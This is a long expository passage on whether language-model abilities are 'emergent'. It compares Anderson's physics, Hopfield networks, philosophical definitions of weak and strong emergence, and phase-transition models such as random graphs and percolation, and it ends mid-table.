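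Specialists have interpreted a 2021 paper by Bommasani and colleagues in two ways. Rogers and Luccioni cite it as their source for "not explicitly trained for", while CSET lists it among the papers that use "emergence" for unexpected jumps with scale. Both readings have some support, since the paper mentions training, surprise and scale within two sentences.

Outside research, the meanings have become even more confused. CSET quotes a *60 Minutes* voiceover saying that some AI systems "are teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have", and notes that no scientific definition of emergence includes models teaching themselves. The science committee of the US House of Representatives wrote that the Stanford "mirage" paper had left Wei and colleagues' work "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". The Stanford researchers disputed that abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably,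 but their argument doesn't address the claim that models acquire abilities nobody designed.

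## What did Anderson mean by "more is different"?

Wei and colleagues trace their general idea of emergence to *More Is Different*, a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. In it, Anderson defended his own field, the physics of solids and other large collections of atoms, against the view that only the study of elementary particles is fundamental. The word "emergence" does not appear in the essay. According to *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a physicist's review of the concept across the sciences, Anderson first used the word in print in 1981, after his Nobel Prize had brought him invitations to speak to biologists.

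### Reductionism without constructionism

Reductionism, as Anderson uses the term, is the hypothesis that one set of fundamental laws controls all matter, living or not. He accepted it fully and thought that most working scientists did too. He rejected what he called the constructionist hypothesis, that someone who knows those laws could work out everything else from them. If that were true, most of science would just apply what particle physicists had discovered. Anderson had recently heard a leader in materials science urge a meeting on "fundamental problems in condensed matter physics" to accept that few or no such problems existed.

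Anderson ordered the sciences so that the basic objects of each obey the laws of the one before. In this order, many-body physics rests on particle physics, chemistry rests on many-body physics, and so on up to psychology and the social sciences. But he wrote that psychology is not applied biology, nor is biology applied chemistry. At each stage "entirely new laws, concepts, and generalizations are necessary", and finding them takes as much creativity as it did at the stage before.

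Anderson meant that larger systems follow new laws, which are compatible with the fundamental laws but which scientists cannot in practice work out from those laws alone. The same fundamental laws, quantum theory and simple electrodynamics, cover all ordinary matter, from a molecule to a crystal. He was not referring to cases where size calls for different fundamental laws, as when astronomers need general relativity for the universe as a whole.

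### From ammonia to crystals

Anderson's main evidence is broken symmetry, which he explains by starting with a very small molecule and moving to larger ones. A law is symmetric if it looks the same from different points of view. The laws that govern ordinary matter, for example, are the same for left and right.

Chemists draw the ammonia molecule as a pyramid, with one nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen has a negative charge and the hydrogens a positive one, so the pyramid has an electric dipole moment, meaning its charge is lopsided. As a graduate student, Anderson found this strange because his professor was teaching him that nothing has a dipole moment.

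The professor's proof, however, applied only to stationary states, which do not change over time, and the pyramid is not one of them. The nitrogen passes between the hydrogens to the other side through a quantum effect called tunnelling, turning the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. The only stationary state is an equal mixture of the pyramid and its inverse, and the mixture has no dipole moment. Ammonia therefore has the symmetry of the laws that govern it, as the proof requires.

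Anderson then considers heavier molecules. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape as ammonia and twice the weight, and he says it inverts at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody had observed it inverting at a measurable rate, although in theory it should invert in a reasonable time. Sugar molecules, with about 40 atoms, do not invert at all, and those made by living things all spiral the same way. At this point, Anderson writes, scientists must ignore the left-right symmetry, which has been "not repealed, but broken".

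Some crystals have a permanent dipole moment. The state with the opposite moment has exactly the same energy, but the crystal is so large that no thermal or quantum disturbance could flip the moment, even over the age of the universe.

The inversion gradually slows across this series of molecules until it no longer matters, with no sudden change at any one molecule. The same laws apply throughout, but the description scientists need changes. The direction an ammonia molecule's pyramid points is temporary, while the direction of a sugar molecule's spiral is a lasting property.

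### New concepts, sudden or not

Krakauer and colleagues take "different" in Anderson's essay to refer to new coarse-grained variables, which summarise many details in a few quantities, and to the rules those variables follow. An engineer who studies flowing water, for instance, can work with pressure and total mass and ignore the position of each molecule. Krakauer and colleagues do not require the change to be abrupt, and they complain that discussions of language models almost always miss Anderson's argument.

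The essay seems to contradict them when Anderson writes that a crystal "suddenly and unpredictably displays an entirely new and very beautiful symmetry". He also says that large systems undergo "mathematically sharp" phase transitions. Someone who defines emergence as sudden and surprising could cite both passages.

However, neither passage makes suddenness or surprise the test. In the next paragraph, Anderson concedes that scientists could deduce the regularity of crystals in the mid-19th century without complicated reasoning. The transitions are exactly sharp only in the limit of infinitely many particles, and he applies the new concepts to systems far from that limit. An atomic nucleus, for example, has too few particles to have a rigorously defined shape, but physicists still describe some nuclei as football-shaped because the energies they absorb and emit resemble those of a large rotating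 body.

Superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance, is Anderson's most spectacular example. He says the broken symmetry behind it was of an unexpected kind. But physicists had known about superconductivity itself for decades, so their problem was to explain it rather than predict it. He emphasises that explaining it took 30 years after they had all the fundamental laws they needed.

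Examples from physics also show that novelty and suddenness are distinct. McKenzie points out that density changes abruptly when a liquid boils, although liquid and gas differ only in degree, and that materials such as glasses acquire new properties smoothly as they cool. He therefore defines an emergent property as one that the whole has and its parts lack. Discontinuity and unpredictability sometimes accompany emergence, but they are not part of his definition.

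### Hopfield's network

Berti and colleagues trace the idea from Anderson to the physicist John Hopfield and then to Wei and colleagues. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) does not cite *More Is Different*, but McKenzie reports that Hopfield drew on Anderson's work on spin glasses, which are disordered magnets. Hopfield asked whether many simple neurons could compute something together, much as many atoms together produce magnetism.

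Each neuron in his model is either on (1) or off (0), and each pair has a connection strength. At random moments, a neuron adds up the strengths of its connections to the neurons that are on, and switches on if the total is above a threshold and off if it is below. A memory is a pattern of ons and offs across the whole network. To store a set of memories, Hopfield set the strength of the connection between neurons i and j to

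T(i, j) = Σ (2V(i) − 1)(2V(j) − 1)

where V is a neuron's value in a memory and the sum runs over all the memories. The strength goes up by 1 for every memory in which the two neurons match, and down by 1 for every memory in which they differ.

The network can then complete a memory from a part of it. Every time a neuron changes, a quantity that Hopfield treats as energy goes down, so the network settles into a nearby stable pattern, which is usually a stored one. In Hopfield's example, an ideal memory would take a fragment of a journal reference, even with an author's name misspelt, and return the full reference. No single neuron can do this. The details of the model also matter little. When Hopfield replaced every connection strength with +1 or −1, the network of 100 neurons made about as many errors with nine memories as it had made with twelve using the original strengths.

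Hopfield used "emergent" to describe what neurons do together that none does alone, and he set no minimum size. His network can store about 0.15 memories per neuron, so 30 neurons can hold four or five memories and 300 can hold about 45. Storing 15 memories therefore meets Wei and colleagues' one-sentence definition, since the small network cannot do it and the large one can. Yet anyone could calculate in advance roughly how many neurons the task needs. Their definition thus identifies a different feature of the network from the one Hopfield called emergent.

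### Steinhardt's version

The essay's title reached Wei and colleagues through a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt. In *future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, Steinhardt (2022) defined emergence as qualitative change that arises from a quantitative increase in scale, and reserved "phase transition" for cases where the change is sharp. His examples of emergence include a sudden change, when enough densely packed uranium sustains a nuclear reaction, and a gradual one, as a growing population frees more people from farming to specialise in other work.

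His machine learning examples vary just as much. A gigabyte of storage cost more than $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990, and cheaper storage helped make it practical for programs to learn from data. He also cites GPT-3's translation scores, which rose from 5 to 25 on a standard measure as model size grew from about 100 million to 400 million parameters.

Steinhardt summarised Anderson as saying that quantitative changes can lead to "qualitatively different and unexpected phenomena", which gives surprise a larger role than it has in Anderson's essay. He also applied the idea to forecasting, arguing that people who extend past trends in AI should expect some of those trends to break. A week later, in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, Steinhardt (2022) described emergence as new capabilities that nobody explicitly designed or intended, arising "simply as a result of scaling".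 This sense of "emergent" concerns what developers intended, which is separate from Anderson's argument about laws.

Steinhardt used "phase transition" only for sharp changes, but Wei and colleagues used it for the qualitative change itself. The general definition they adapted from him has a basis in Anderson's essay, which describes quantitative differences becoming qualitative ones and, at the end, attributes the idea to Marx. McKenzie traces the idea further back, to Hegel. But it is the least specific point in Anderson's essay, and the definition leaves out his claim about laws and concepts.

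The two texts sound most alike on extrapolation. Anderson writes that large aggregates are not to be understood through "a simple extrapolation of the properties of a few particles". He was talking about understanding a whole from the laws of its parts, whereas Wei and colleagues meant predicting a larger model's score from the scores of smaller models. Someone can predict correctly without that kind of understanding. For example, someone who extended the trend in how often molecules invert, from ammonia to phosphorus trifluoride, would correctly guess that sugar hardly ever does, but would still need the concept of a lasting left- or right-handed form to do chemistry with it.

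### Are parameters like atoms?

Enlarging a neural network differs from growing a crystal, although both add more parts of the same kind. The atoms of an element are identical, and a crystal forms without anyone adjusting them. Training gives each of a network's parameters its own value, derived from an enormous amount of human writing. OpenAI also trained each size of GPT-3 separately, rather than adding parameters to a smaller model. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that trained systems have no obvious "free" structure of the kind that atoms produce. They call emergence in trained systems "knowledge-in" and emergence in systems such as crystals "knowledge-out".

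This difference does not by itself defeat the analogy. Anderson's hierarchy includes cells, minds and societies, whose parts are far from identical. He also proposed a stage beyond the ordinary crystal, a regular structure whose contents vary from place to place so that it can carry information. His example was DNA. A neural network, with its repeated layers and individually set parameters, fits the description reasonably well. The connections in Hopfield's network also had individual values, calculated from the memories, yet the network's collective ability survived crude changes to those values. Krakauer and colleagues accept that trained systems can have large-scale properties that make small details unnecessary for prediction.

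Neural networks also illustrate the failure of constructionism. Developers know every parameter of their models and the exact arithmetic that combines them, but they cannot tell from inspecting 175 billion numbers whether the model can add. They can find out by running the model, which matters for whether its abilities are weakly or strongly emergent.

The argument that language model researchers borrowed only Anderson's slogan rests on the kind of evidence they offered. Wei and colleagues compiled test scores. A score for three-digit addition is a percentage of correct answers whether the model has 125 million parameters or 175 billion, so the scaling curve does not show that the larger model needs a new description. Physicists usually identify a new state of matter by finding which symmetry has broken and an order parameter, a quantity that measures the breaking. McKenzie says that finding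 these often takes brilliant insight, and that language model researchers are still struggling to agree on measures that show clear discontinuities.

McKenzie nevertheless counts the abilities of large models as emergent, because small versions lack them and nobody explicitly designed them. He also suggests comparing a system with a random arrangement of its parts, and notes that some models perform almost randomly until they reach a certain size. This confuses random performance on a task with a random arrangement of parts. The 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 could hardly add but did well on trivia, so its parameters were far from randomly arranged.

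Berti and colleagues treat each order of magnitude in parameters or training compute as one of Anderson's levels of complexity. That doesn't work, because his levels differ in their laws and concepts, and a tenfold increase in parameters doesn't guarantee new laws or new concepts. Elsewhere in the survey, they take a stricter view and say that an abrupt curve is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for emergence in Anderson's sense.

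"Slogan" is a fair description of the 2022 definition. Wei and colleagues could have defined emergent abilities the same way without Anderson's essay, and his argument doesn't support their claims about thresholds and prediction. Whether his idea applies to the networks themselves depends on whether researchers can find new variables and rules inside them. Anderson was cautious about such extensions. He wrote that there "may well be no useful parallel" between the way complexity appears in simple physical systems and the way it appears in biology and culture, except that scientists can generally take a complex system apart far more easily than they can derive it from its parts.

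## Are language model abilities weakly or strongly emergent?

Anderson described large systems that obey the laws of their parts but need further laws and concepts of their own. Most philosophers of emergence likewise treat it as dependence on the parts together with some autonomy from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* illustrates this with a tornado, which at any moment depends on the dust, debris and ultimately the particles that compose it. But it remains the same tornado as the dust comes and goes, and people can understand tornadoes well without knowing any particle physics.

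Accounts of emergence differ mainly over how much autonomy they require. Weak emergence is compatible with physicalism, the view that the fundamental physical facts determine all the others. Strong emergence requires more autonomy than physicalism allows. Philosophers define each in several ways, and whether a language model's abilities count as weakly or strongly emergent depends on the definition.

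### Rival definitions

In 1925, the philosopher C. D. Broad wrote that the characteristic properties of an emergent whole "cannot, even in theory, be deduced" from complete knowledge of its parts, studied separately or in other combinations. He thought chemical compounds had such properties, but accepted that he would be proved wrong if someone later derived them. Soon afterwards, quantum mechanics explained chemical bonding. Broad was firmer about experiences such as seeing blue. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence*, he held that even a "mathematical archangel", who knew the whole structure of the physical world and could do any calculation, could not have predicted them.

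David Chalmers drew the modern distinction in 2006, and McKenzie quotes his definitions. A phenomenon is weakly emergent if it arises from a lower level but truths about it are unexpected given the principles of that level. It is strongly emergent if truths about it "are not deducible even in principle" from truths at the lower level. Broad's archangel could deduce any weakly emergent phenomenon from the lower level.

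Mark Bedau had defined weak emergence in 1997 without mentioning surprise. In his definition, a large-scale feature is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the small-scale facts, but only by simulation, which means starting with the state of every part and applying the rules step by step. Even an ideal calculator would have to run the simulation. Bedau called this "a purely formal notion", because it depends on which derivations exist, regardless of who does them.

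In *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, Wilson (2024) defines emergence in terms of causal powers, which are what a feature enables its owner to bring about. For example, a magnet attracts pins because it is magnetic and falls when dropped because it has mass. Her definitions of weak and strong emergence respond to a problem that the philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised. Suppose that thirst makes someone reach for a glass of water. The thirst depends on a brain state that seems sufficient to move the arm, so the thirst itself appears to contribute nothing to the movement.

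Wilson sees two ways for thirst to be a real cause that is distinct from the brain state:

- **Strong emergence:** thirst has at least one power that the brain state lacks. Physical causes alone would then not account for everything the arm does.
- **Weak emergence:** thirst has some of the brain state's powers but not all of them. It still makes a difference of its own, because the person would have reached for the glass even if a slightly different brain state had produced the thirst.

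Wilson rejects definitions of strong emergence that rely on a failure of deduction or prediction. Such failures also occur in artificial systems, where she thinks strong emergence is "clearly not at issue".

### Gliders in the Game of Life

The standard example of an artificial system of this kind is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It is played on an infinite grid of square cells, each live or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live, and a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live. All other cells are dead at the next step.

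In the Game of Life, five live cells in a certain arrangement form a glider. Four steps later, the same arrangement reappears one cell further along a diagonal, so the glider seems to move across the grid, although no cell moves. The glider is weakly emergent in Chalmers's sense because few people who had only read the rules would expect a travelling object, but anyone can deduce it by applying the rules on squared paper.

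The glider is a less clear case on Bedau's definition, because someone who has worked through four steps can predict that a lone glider will be 1,000 cells further along after 4,000 steps, without simulating the rest. The R-pentomino, a different arrangement of five cells, is a better example. It grows and changes for 1,103 steps before settling into a collection of simple shapes with 116 live cells in all, including six gliders that travel outwards for ever. The known way to obtain those numbers is to run all 1,103 steps.

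Wilson thinks that Bedau's criterion does not establish weak emergence in her sense, because a reductionist can still say that the pattern is just a complicated arrangement of cells. She suggests that gliders may qualify instead because they have fewer degrees of freedom, the independent quantities needed to specify a state. To follow a lone glider, an observer needs only its position, its direction and its stage in the four-step cycle, not the state of every cell around it. Either way, the glider is not strongly emergent, because it does nothing beyond what the cells and rules already do.

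### Applying the definitions to a trained network

A trained network resembles the Game of Life in that its developers know its starting state and rules completely. The starting state is the input and the weights, which set the strength of the connections between the network's simple computing units, called neurons. The rules are the arithmetic that combines the input with the weights. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, accepts that a trained network with fixed weights is in theory deterministic. Developers add randomness to the choice of each token, and differences in how machines round numbers add a little more, but someone who recorded the random numbers and copied the rounding could reproduce the output exactly.

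Processing one token with the largest GPT-3 model takes about 350 billion multiplications and additions. Each step is elementary, but a person doing one per second without sleeping would need about 11,000 years.

GPT-3's ability to add was weakly emergent in Chalmers's sense when OpenAI reported it in 2020, at least for those who had not anticipated it. Nobody is surprised now that a large model can add. If "unexpected" means surprising to researchers, the ability is no longer emergent, even though the model has not changed. If it means unexpected to someone who knows only the network's arithmetic, the ability is still emergent, but so is almost everything else the model does. Someone who knew only that the network performs 350 billion multiplications and additions would have no more reason to expect trivia or translation than sums.

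Bedau's definition also seems to apply, although what has to be simulated depends on what is given. If the weights are given, the way to find the model's score is to run it on the test. If only the training recipe is given, the model has to be trained first. Simulating a network differs from simulating the weather, because a simulated network produces real answers, while a simulated storm produces no real rain. Havlík therefore prefers the term "realisation", because developers find out which abilities a network will have by making them occur.

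On Wilson's definition of weak emergence, the ability to add has some but not all of the causal powers of the model's weights. The ability helps produce answers to sums, while the weights also help produce answers about history. Different weights, such as those from another training run, can give a model the same ability, much as different brain states can underlie the same thirst.

### The argument against strong emergence

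The case against strong emergence is that a model's score on a benchmark can be deduced from facts about its parts. A behavioural ability, such as three-digit addition, means giving certain outputs for certain inputs. The weights, the input, the network's arithmetic operations and any random numbers determine each output. Anyone with enough time could therefore calculate the model's answers to all 2,000 of Brown and colleagues' sums and count how many were right. Because the score can be deduced this way, the ability is not strongly emergent in Chalmers's sense. It isn't strongly emergent in Wilson's sense either, since the network's answers need no cause beyond the weights and the arithmetic operations.

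Someone could still argue for strong emergence by denying that the arithmetic fully determines the outputs. They would have to hold that once a network can add, a power of the network as a whole sometimes makes the computer's chips return results that differ from the arithmetic they are built to perform. Engineers could test this by checking the chips. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Brian McLaughlin as saying there is "not a scintilla of evidence" for new powers of this kind in nature. Wilson considers that an overstatement, but her candidate for such a power is human free will, and she finds little current support for strong emergence in complex systems without minds.

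A subtler objection is that the deduction uses concepts that do not occur at the lower level. McKenzie believes most physicists accept only weak emergence, but he reports that the physicists George Ellis and Barbara Drossel argue for strong emergence in solids and liquids on these grounds. They say that explanations of large-scale phenomena in terms of particles often rely on large-scale concepts that are not part of the theory of the particles. Similarly, deducing a language model's abilities from its weights would use concepts such as "sum" and "correct", which are not labelled in the weights.

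This objection is weak for addition. The examiner supplies the concept of a correct sum, which is itself arithmetic, and can apply it as easily to calculated answers as to answers from a running model. Translation is harder to define, but a bilingual judge could also grade a translation calculated by hand. Wilson answers a related argument, about the shape of water molecules, by saying that an explanation may need higher-level terms even when the thing explained has no new powers.

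One could also deny that abilities are only behaviour. Chalmers argues that physicalism is false because people can conceive of a world physically identical to this one but without any conscious experience. Someone who accepts this, and thinks that real addition requires understanding and that understanding requires consciousness, could agree that a model's outputs are deducible and still deny that its ability to add is. But this is a claim about minds, and benchmark accuracy, which is how Wei and colleagues measure the abilities in their table, is not evidence for it.

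### Havlík's case for emergence

Havlík, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that the abilities of language models are genuinely emergent because nobody can derive a network's large-scale behaviour analytically from its neurons. Each neuron performs a simple, well-understood operation, adding up weighted signals and passing on a result. An ability such as recognising cats is spread across the weights rather than located in any one neuron or layer, and nobody can work backwards analytically from the ability to what each neuron does. He also argues that nobody can derive a model's abilities from its training text, or trace an ability back to the particular text that produced it.

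Havlík attributes this to non-linearity. In a linear system, the effect of several inputs together is the sum of their separate effects, and a stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single layer. Neural networks apply a non-linear function at each layer, which lets them learn complicated patterns but also makes training very sensitive to the initial weights. He cites Summers and Dinneen (2021), who found that changing one initial weight by about one part in ten billion could have the same effect as choosing new values for all of them. He compares networks to cellular automata, such as the Game of Life, and suggests that Bedau's principle might apply to them.

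If "derive analytically" means finding the answer by a shorter route than running the network, this is a reasonable case for weak emergence. But Havlík sometimes makes a stronger claim. In discussing grokking, where a network suddenly starts to generalise long after memorising its training examples, he writes that there is no satisfactory way "in principle and even more so in practice" to deduce the generalisation from a description of each neuron's activity. If he is also ruling out deduction by simulation, this conflicts with his view that a trained network is deterministic. Sensitivity to the starting point doesn't resolve this conflict, because he also says that chaotic systems, such as the weather, are deterministic.

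The sensitivity result also concerns which network a training run produces, and two different networks can have much the same abilities. Some large-scale properties of networks are quite stable. Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law predicts a large model's loss from the losses of smaller ones, even though every model ends up with different weights. This prediction isn't derived from the neurons, but it shows that some overall properties of a network can be predicted even when its details can't.

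Havlík presents Hopfield's 1982 memory network as a forerunner of today's emergent abilities, but physicists have been able to analyze that network mathematically. McKenzie describes how they used the theory of disordered magnets to calculate a capacity of about 0.14 memories per neuron, close to Hopfield's original estimate. So a collective ability that arises from non-linear interaction among many simple neurons can sometimes be derived without simulation. The need for simulation has to be shown for each ability, and for three-digit addition in GPT-3 the only evidence is that nobody has published a shorter derivation.

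The rest of Havlík's argument is that the whole network can do things that no single neuron can. That is true, but it isn't enough to show emergence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no part of an object has the weight of the whole, yet nobody considers weight emergent, because it is the sum of the parts' weights. Havlík's appeal to non-linearity excludes weight, but it doesn't exclude an untrained network that produces gibberish. Its neurons also interact non-linearly, and the way to find out what it will produce is to run it.

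### Does weak emergence cover too much?

Untrained networks are one example of a general problem with Bedau's definition. For many programs, nobody knows a quicker way to get the result than to run them. Websites, for instance, often store passwords in scrambled form, using a program that applies the same scrambling function hundreds of thousands of times. Cryptographers design the program so that there is no shortcut. It is short and they understand every line. Its output fits "derivable only by simulation" as well as anything a language model does, but few people would call it emergent.

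Bedau's definition of weak emergence also does not distinguish one ability from another. Researchers had to run the GPT-3 models to find out that the largest could usually add three-digit numbers and that the smallest almost never could. Under this definition, the small model's failure is as emergent as the large model's success, and so are the TriviaQA scores of the models in between.

Wilson lists the charge that emergence is "trivially fulfilled" among the standard worries about the concept, and her own definition of weak emergence is so broad that, she argues, tables and baseballs satisfy it. This is not a problem for her, because she wants to know whether the objects of everyday life and the sciences are real and have effects of their own. But such a broad definition will not help to decide which of 200 BIG-Bench tasks are special.

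A defender of Bedau's definition can reply that weak emergence comes in degrees. One could measure the degree by comparing how much computation a full simulation takes with how much the best shortcut takes. Predicting a lone glider over 4,000 steps takes only four simulated steps and a little arithmetic, so the glider is hardly emergent. For the R-pentomino, no shortcut is known. Calculating the average capacity of a large Hopfield network takes a single multiplication, while finding GPT-3's score on addition requires running the model.

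This could separate some abilities from others, particularly if forecasts from smaller models count as shortcuts. A trend line through the smaller models predicts the largest GPT-3's trivia score fairly well but its addition score very poorly. Addition would then be more emergent than trivia, as Wei and colleagues wanted. However, the distinction would then rest on predictability, a practical criterion that depends on the forecasting method, and no longer on Bedau's formal notion.

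Treating emergence as a matter of degree also leaves the password program near the top of the scale. Since it is very hard to prove that no shortcut exists, any practical measure would depend on the shortcuts people have found so far. If researchers worked out how a network adds and could identify the ability from its weights, the ability would count as less emergent, even though the network had not changed. Havlík does not propose a measure of degree.

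### One model's parts, or two models?

Even a good measure would address a different question from the one Wei and colleagues asked. Philosophers who ask whether a network's ability is emergent compare the network with its own parts, usually at a single time. Both of Wilson's definitions, for example, require an emergent feature to depend on the parts at the time it occurs. The scale-based definition instead compares the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with smaller models, which are not parts of it.

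Comparing a system with a smaller one can give the opposite result from comparing it with its parts. A thick phone book can supply numbers that a thin one cannot, so the ability to look up a particular person can be absent from the smaller book and present in the larger one. But the thick book is just a collection of entries that each supply a number, so the whole has nothing new relative to its parts. Conversely, even the smallest GPT-3 could answer some trivia questions, which no single neuron in it could do, but this ability improved too smoothly with size for Wei and colleagues to count it as emergent.

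Havlík's objection to the scale-based definition rests on this difference. He asks readers to imagine that developers had only ever built large models, all with the abilities in question. Nobody could then define the abilities as missing from small models, but they would still arise from the interactions of neurons and need explaining. He concludes that the scale-based definition is "too phenomenological" because it describes the shape of a graph and ignores the mechanism. The thought experiment shows that the definition misses what he means by emergence, but not that Wei and colleagues were wrong to want a definition that researchers can apply using only test scores.

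Some philosophers compare a system with its own earlier behavior rather than with its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Alexander Rueger and Patrick McGivern on emergence over time, in which a slight change in an underlying quantity causes a single system to abruptly behave in a qualitatively new way. Grokking may be an example, since it happens to one network during training while its size stays the same. A scaling curve looks similar, but each point on it is a different network.

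## Are jumps in ability phase transitions?

Physicists have an exact theory of how a small change in one quantity can put a system into a qualitatively different state, and writers on language models often borrow its vocabulary. Berti and colleagues introduce emergent abilities by analogy with phase transitions, as sudden shifts at a critical scale. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "phase transition" broadly for qualitative shifts in a model's behaviour or internals, without assuming that the shifts are discontinuous.

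GPT-3's three-digit addition easily qualifies in that broad sense, because a model that usually adds correctly is qualitatively different from one that hardly ever does. Physicists use the term in a narrower sense, which does not require everything the analogy suggests.

### Control parameters and order parameters

A control parameter is a quantity that an experimenter varies, such as temperature. An order parameter is a quantity whose value shows which phase the system is in. For a bar of iron, the order parameter is the magnetisation. Above about 770 °C, the atoms' magnetic directions are disordered and cancel out, so the magnetisation is zero. Below that temperature they tend to line up, and the magnetisation is not zero.

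In a discontinuous transition, the order parameter jumps. When water boils at normal pressure, its density falls by a factor of about 1,600 at a single temperature. In a continuous transition, the order parameter grows from zero without a jump. Iron cooled to just below 770 °C is only weakly magnetic, and its magnetisation climbs steeply as the temperature drops further.

Even a continuous transition has an exact location, because the magnetisation curve has a sharp corner where it leaves zero. The curve is non-analytic there, meaning that no single power series describes it on both sides. Strictly, the corner exists only in an infinitely large system. For any finite number of atoms, statistical physics gives the magnetisation as a ratio of finite sums of smooth terms, so the curve is smooth everywhere. A real bar has so many atoms that the rounding is too small to measure.

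### The random graph

A random graph shows all of this in a formula that can be solved with a calculator. The graph has n points, and each pair is linked with probability c/n, so each point has c links on average. This average, the mean degree, is the control parameter. The links join the points into clusters, and the order parameter is S, the share of points in the largest cluster.

To find S, consider how a point could fail to belong to the largest cluster. It must have no link to any of the roughly Sn points in the cluster, and the chance of missing them all is (1 − c/n)^(Sn). As n grows, this approaches exp(−cS). A point is outside the cluster with probability 1 − S, so

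S = 1 − exp(−cS)

S = 0 always solves this equation. If the mean degree c is 1 or less, it is the only solution, and the largest cluster holds a negligible share of an infinite graph. If c is above 1, there is also a positive solution, which is the largest cluster's actual share. This share is about 0.18 at c = 1.1, 0.58 at c = 1.5 and 0.80 at c = 2. When c is just above 1, S is roughly 2(c − 1), so at c = 1.01 the largest cluster holds about 2% of the points.

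The random graph therefore has a true phase transition, at which isolated fragments give way to one cluster that spans much of the graph. Yet S does not jump, and anyone can calculate in advance where the transition lies and how large the cluster will be at any mean degree. So a phase transition need not involve a jump or be unpredictable.

In a finite graph, the corner disappears because the average share of the largest cluster is a polynomial, and therefore smooth, function of the link probability. At a mean degree of 1, the largest cluster in a graph of n points has on the order of n^(2/3) points, which is around 10% of the graph for a thousand points, 1% for a million and 0.1% for a billion. The range of mean degrees over which the transition is blurred shrinks in the same way as the graph grows.

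The transition would look discontinuous if a graph scored 1 when its largest cluster held at least half the points and 0 otherwise. For a very large graph, the score would jump from 0 to 1 at a mean degree of 1.39, although the graph itself has no transition there.

### What plays each part in a language model?

On a scaling curve, the natural choices are scale for the control parameter and accuracy for the order parameter, but these leave no separate system size to take to infinity. A physicist varies the temperature of a system with a fixed number of atoms, then asks how the curve changes for larger systems. On the GPT-3 curve for addition, size is already the horizontal axis. Training larger networks will not change the accuracy of a network with 50 billion parameters or turn a steep rise near that point into a true corner.

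Training time is another possible control parameter. Researchers have described both grokking and the formation of induction heads (components that continue a repeated pattern) as phase transitions during training. Barez and colleagues warn that sharp changes in overall performance can come from many components that each change gradually.

Krakauer and colleagues stress two differences between jumps in accuracy and physical transitions. One is that the control parameter in physics is typically a single number, such as temperature, whereas "scale" stands for something with a huge number of dimensions: human text made of interdependent tokens, the interdependent parameters of a network in training, or both.

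Part of this difference comes from experimental control. Phase transitions in physics can also depend on several parameters. For example, the boiling point of water depends on pressure, so physicists draw the boundary between liquid and gas as a line on a chart of temperature and pressure. GPT-3 and LaMDA rose above chance on the same arithmetic test at different sizes, which could be two points on a similar boundary that also depends on the training text and training recipe. But nobody has a unit for either of those, so researchers cannot vary them by a set amount the way an engineer can raise pressure by one atmosphere.

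Language model abilities also may not have distinct phases. Krakauer and colleagues note that some jumps may be continuous improvements under other metrics. In the limit of infinite size, the order parameter of a random graph is exactly zero throughout one phase, which separates that phase from the other. Accuracy on addition has no such region, since even the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 did better than blind guessing, and the 13-billion-parameter version, at about 8%, could belong to either side of the jump. A jump is also not enough to show a new phase. A computer program may fail until its last loop is in place and then work perfectly, but Krakauer and colleagues say that this discontinuity does not make the improvement emergent.

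Evidence for distinct phases would be stronger if models near the threshold fell into two groups with few in between. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports this pattern for small models trained from different seeds. Theorists have also built simplified accounts of learning in which they can state the control parameter and derive the threshold.

### Skills learned one at a time

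In 2023, Michaud and colleagues proposed the quantisation model, in which a network's knowledge consists of discrete skills, each either learned or not. As *From Approximation to Emergence* presents it, the loss is approximately the sum of the frequencies of the skills that the network has not yet learned:

loss ≈ Σ pᵢ, over all skills i not yet learned

Here pᵢ is how often the text requires skill i. Networks learn common skills before rare ones, and the frequencies have a heavy tail, meaning that the many rare skills together matter a good deal.

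Suppose a skill's frequency falls with the square of its rank, so that the second most common skill is needed a quarter as often as the most common. After a network has learned the n most common skills, its loss is close to 0.61/n, a power law like the scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues measured. Learning the hundredth skill lowers the loss by only 1%, but the network goes from failing to passing any test that depends on that skill. The model thus gives a mechanism for the contrast that Ganguli and colleagues described between smooth loss and abrupt abilities.

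However, the quantisation model assumes that skills are all-or-nothing, so it does not show that abilities undergo phase transitions. It derives the smooth curve from these jumps, whereas in a random graph a large-scale change arises from links that are individually trivial.

A related model partly explains the jumps. Its tasks are sparse parity problems, in which a network must work out whether a few chosen digits in a string of 0s and 1s contain an odd number of 1s. In a simplified version that theorists can solve exactly, each skill follows an S-shaped curve that can be steep but is smooth at every point. The curve's position depends on the amount of data, the model size and the training time.

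### Percolating concepts

Lubana and colleagues' percolation model is closer to the physics of phase transitions. Percolation is the formation of a cluster that spans a whole network, as in the random graph. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the points in the model are concepts or regularities that a neural network has learned from its training text, and two points are linked if the neural network can combine them. An ability appears when the concepts it requires belong to one large connected cluster.

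The random graph can illustrate how this would look on a test. Suppose each question requires several random concepts, and the network answers correctly only if all of them are in the largest cluster. The table gives the share of questions it would get right, assuming a very large graph.

| Average links per concept | Concepts in the largest cluster | Two-concept questions | Five-concept questions |
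|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 3% | 0.02% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 34% | 7% |
| 2.0 | 80% | 63% | 32% |
| 3.0 | 94% | 88% | 74% |

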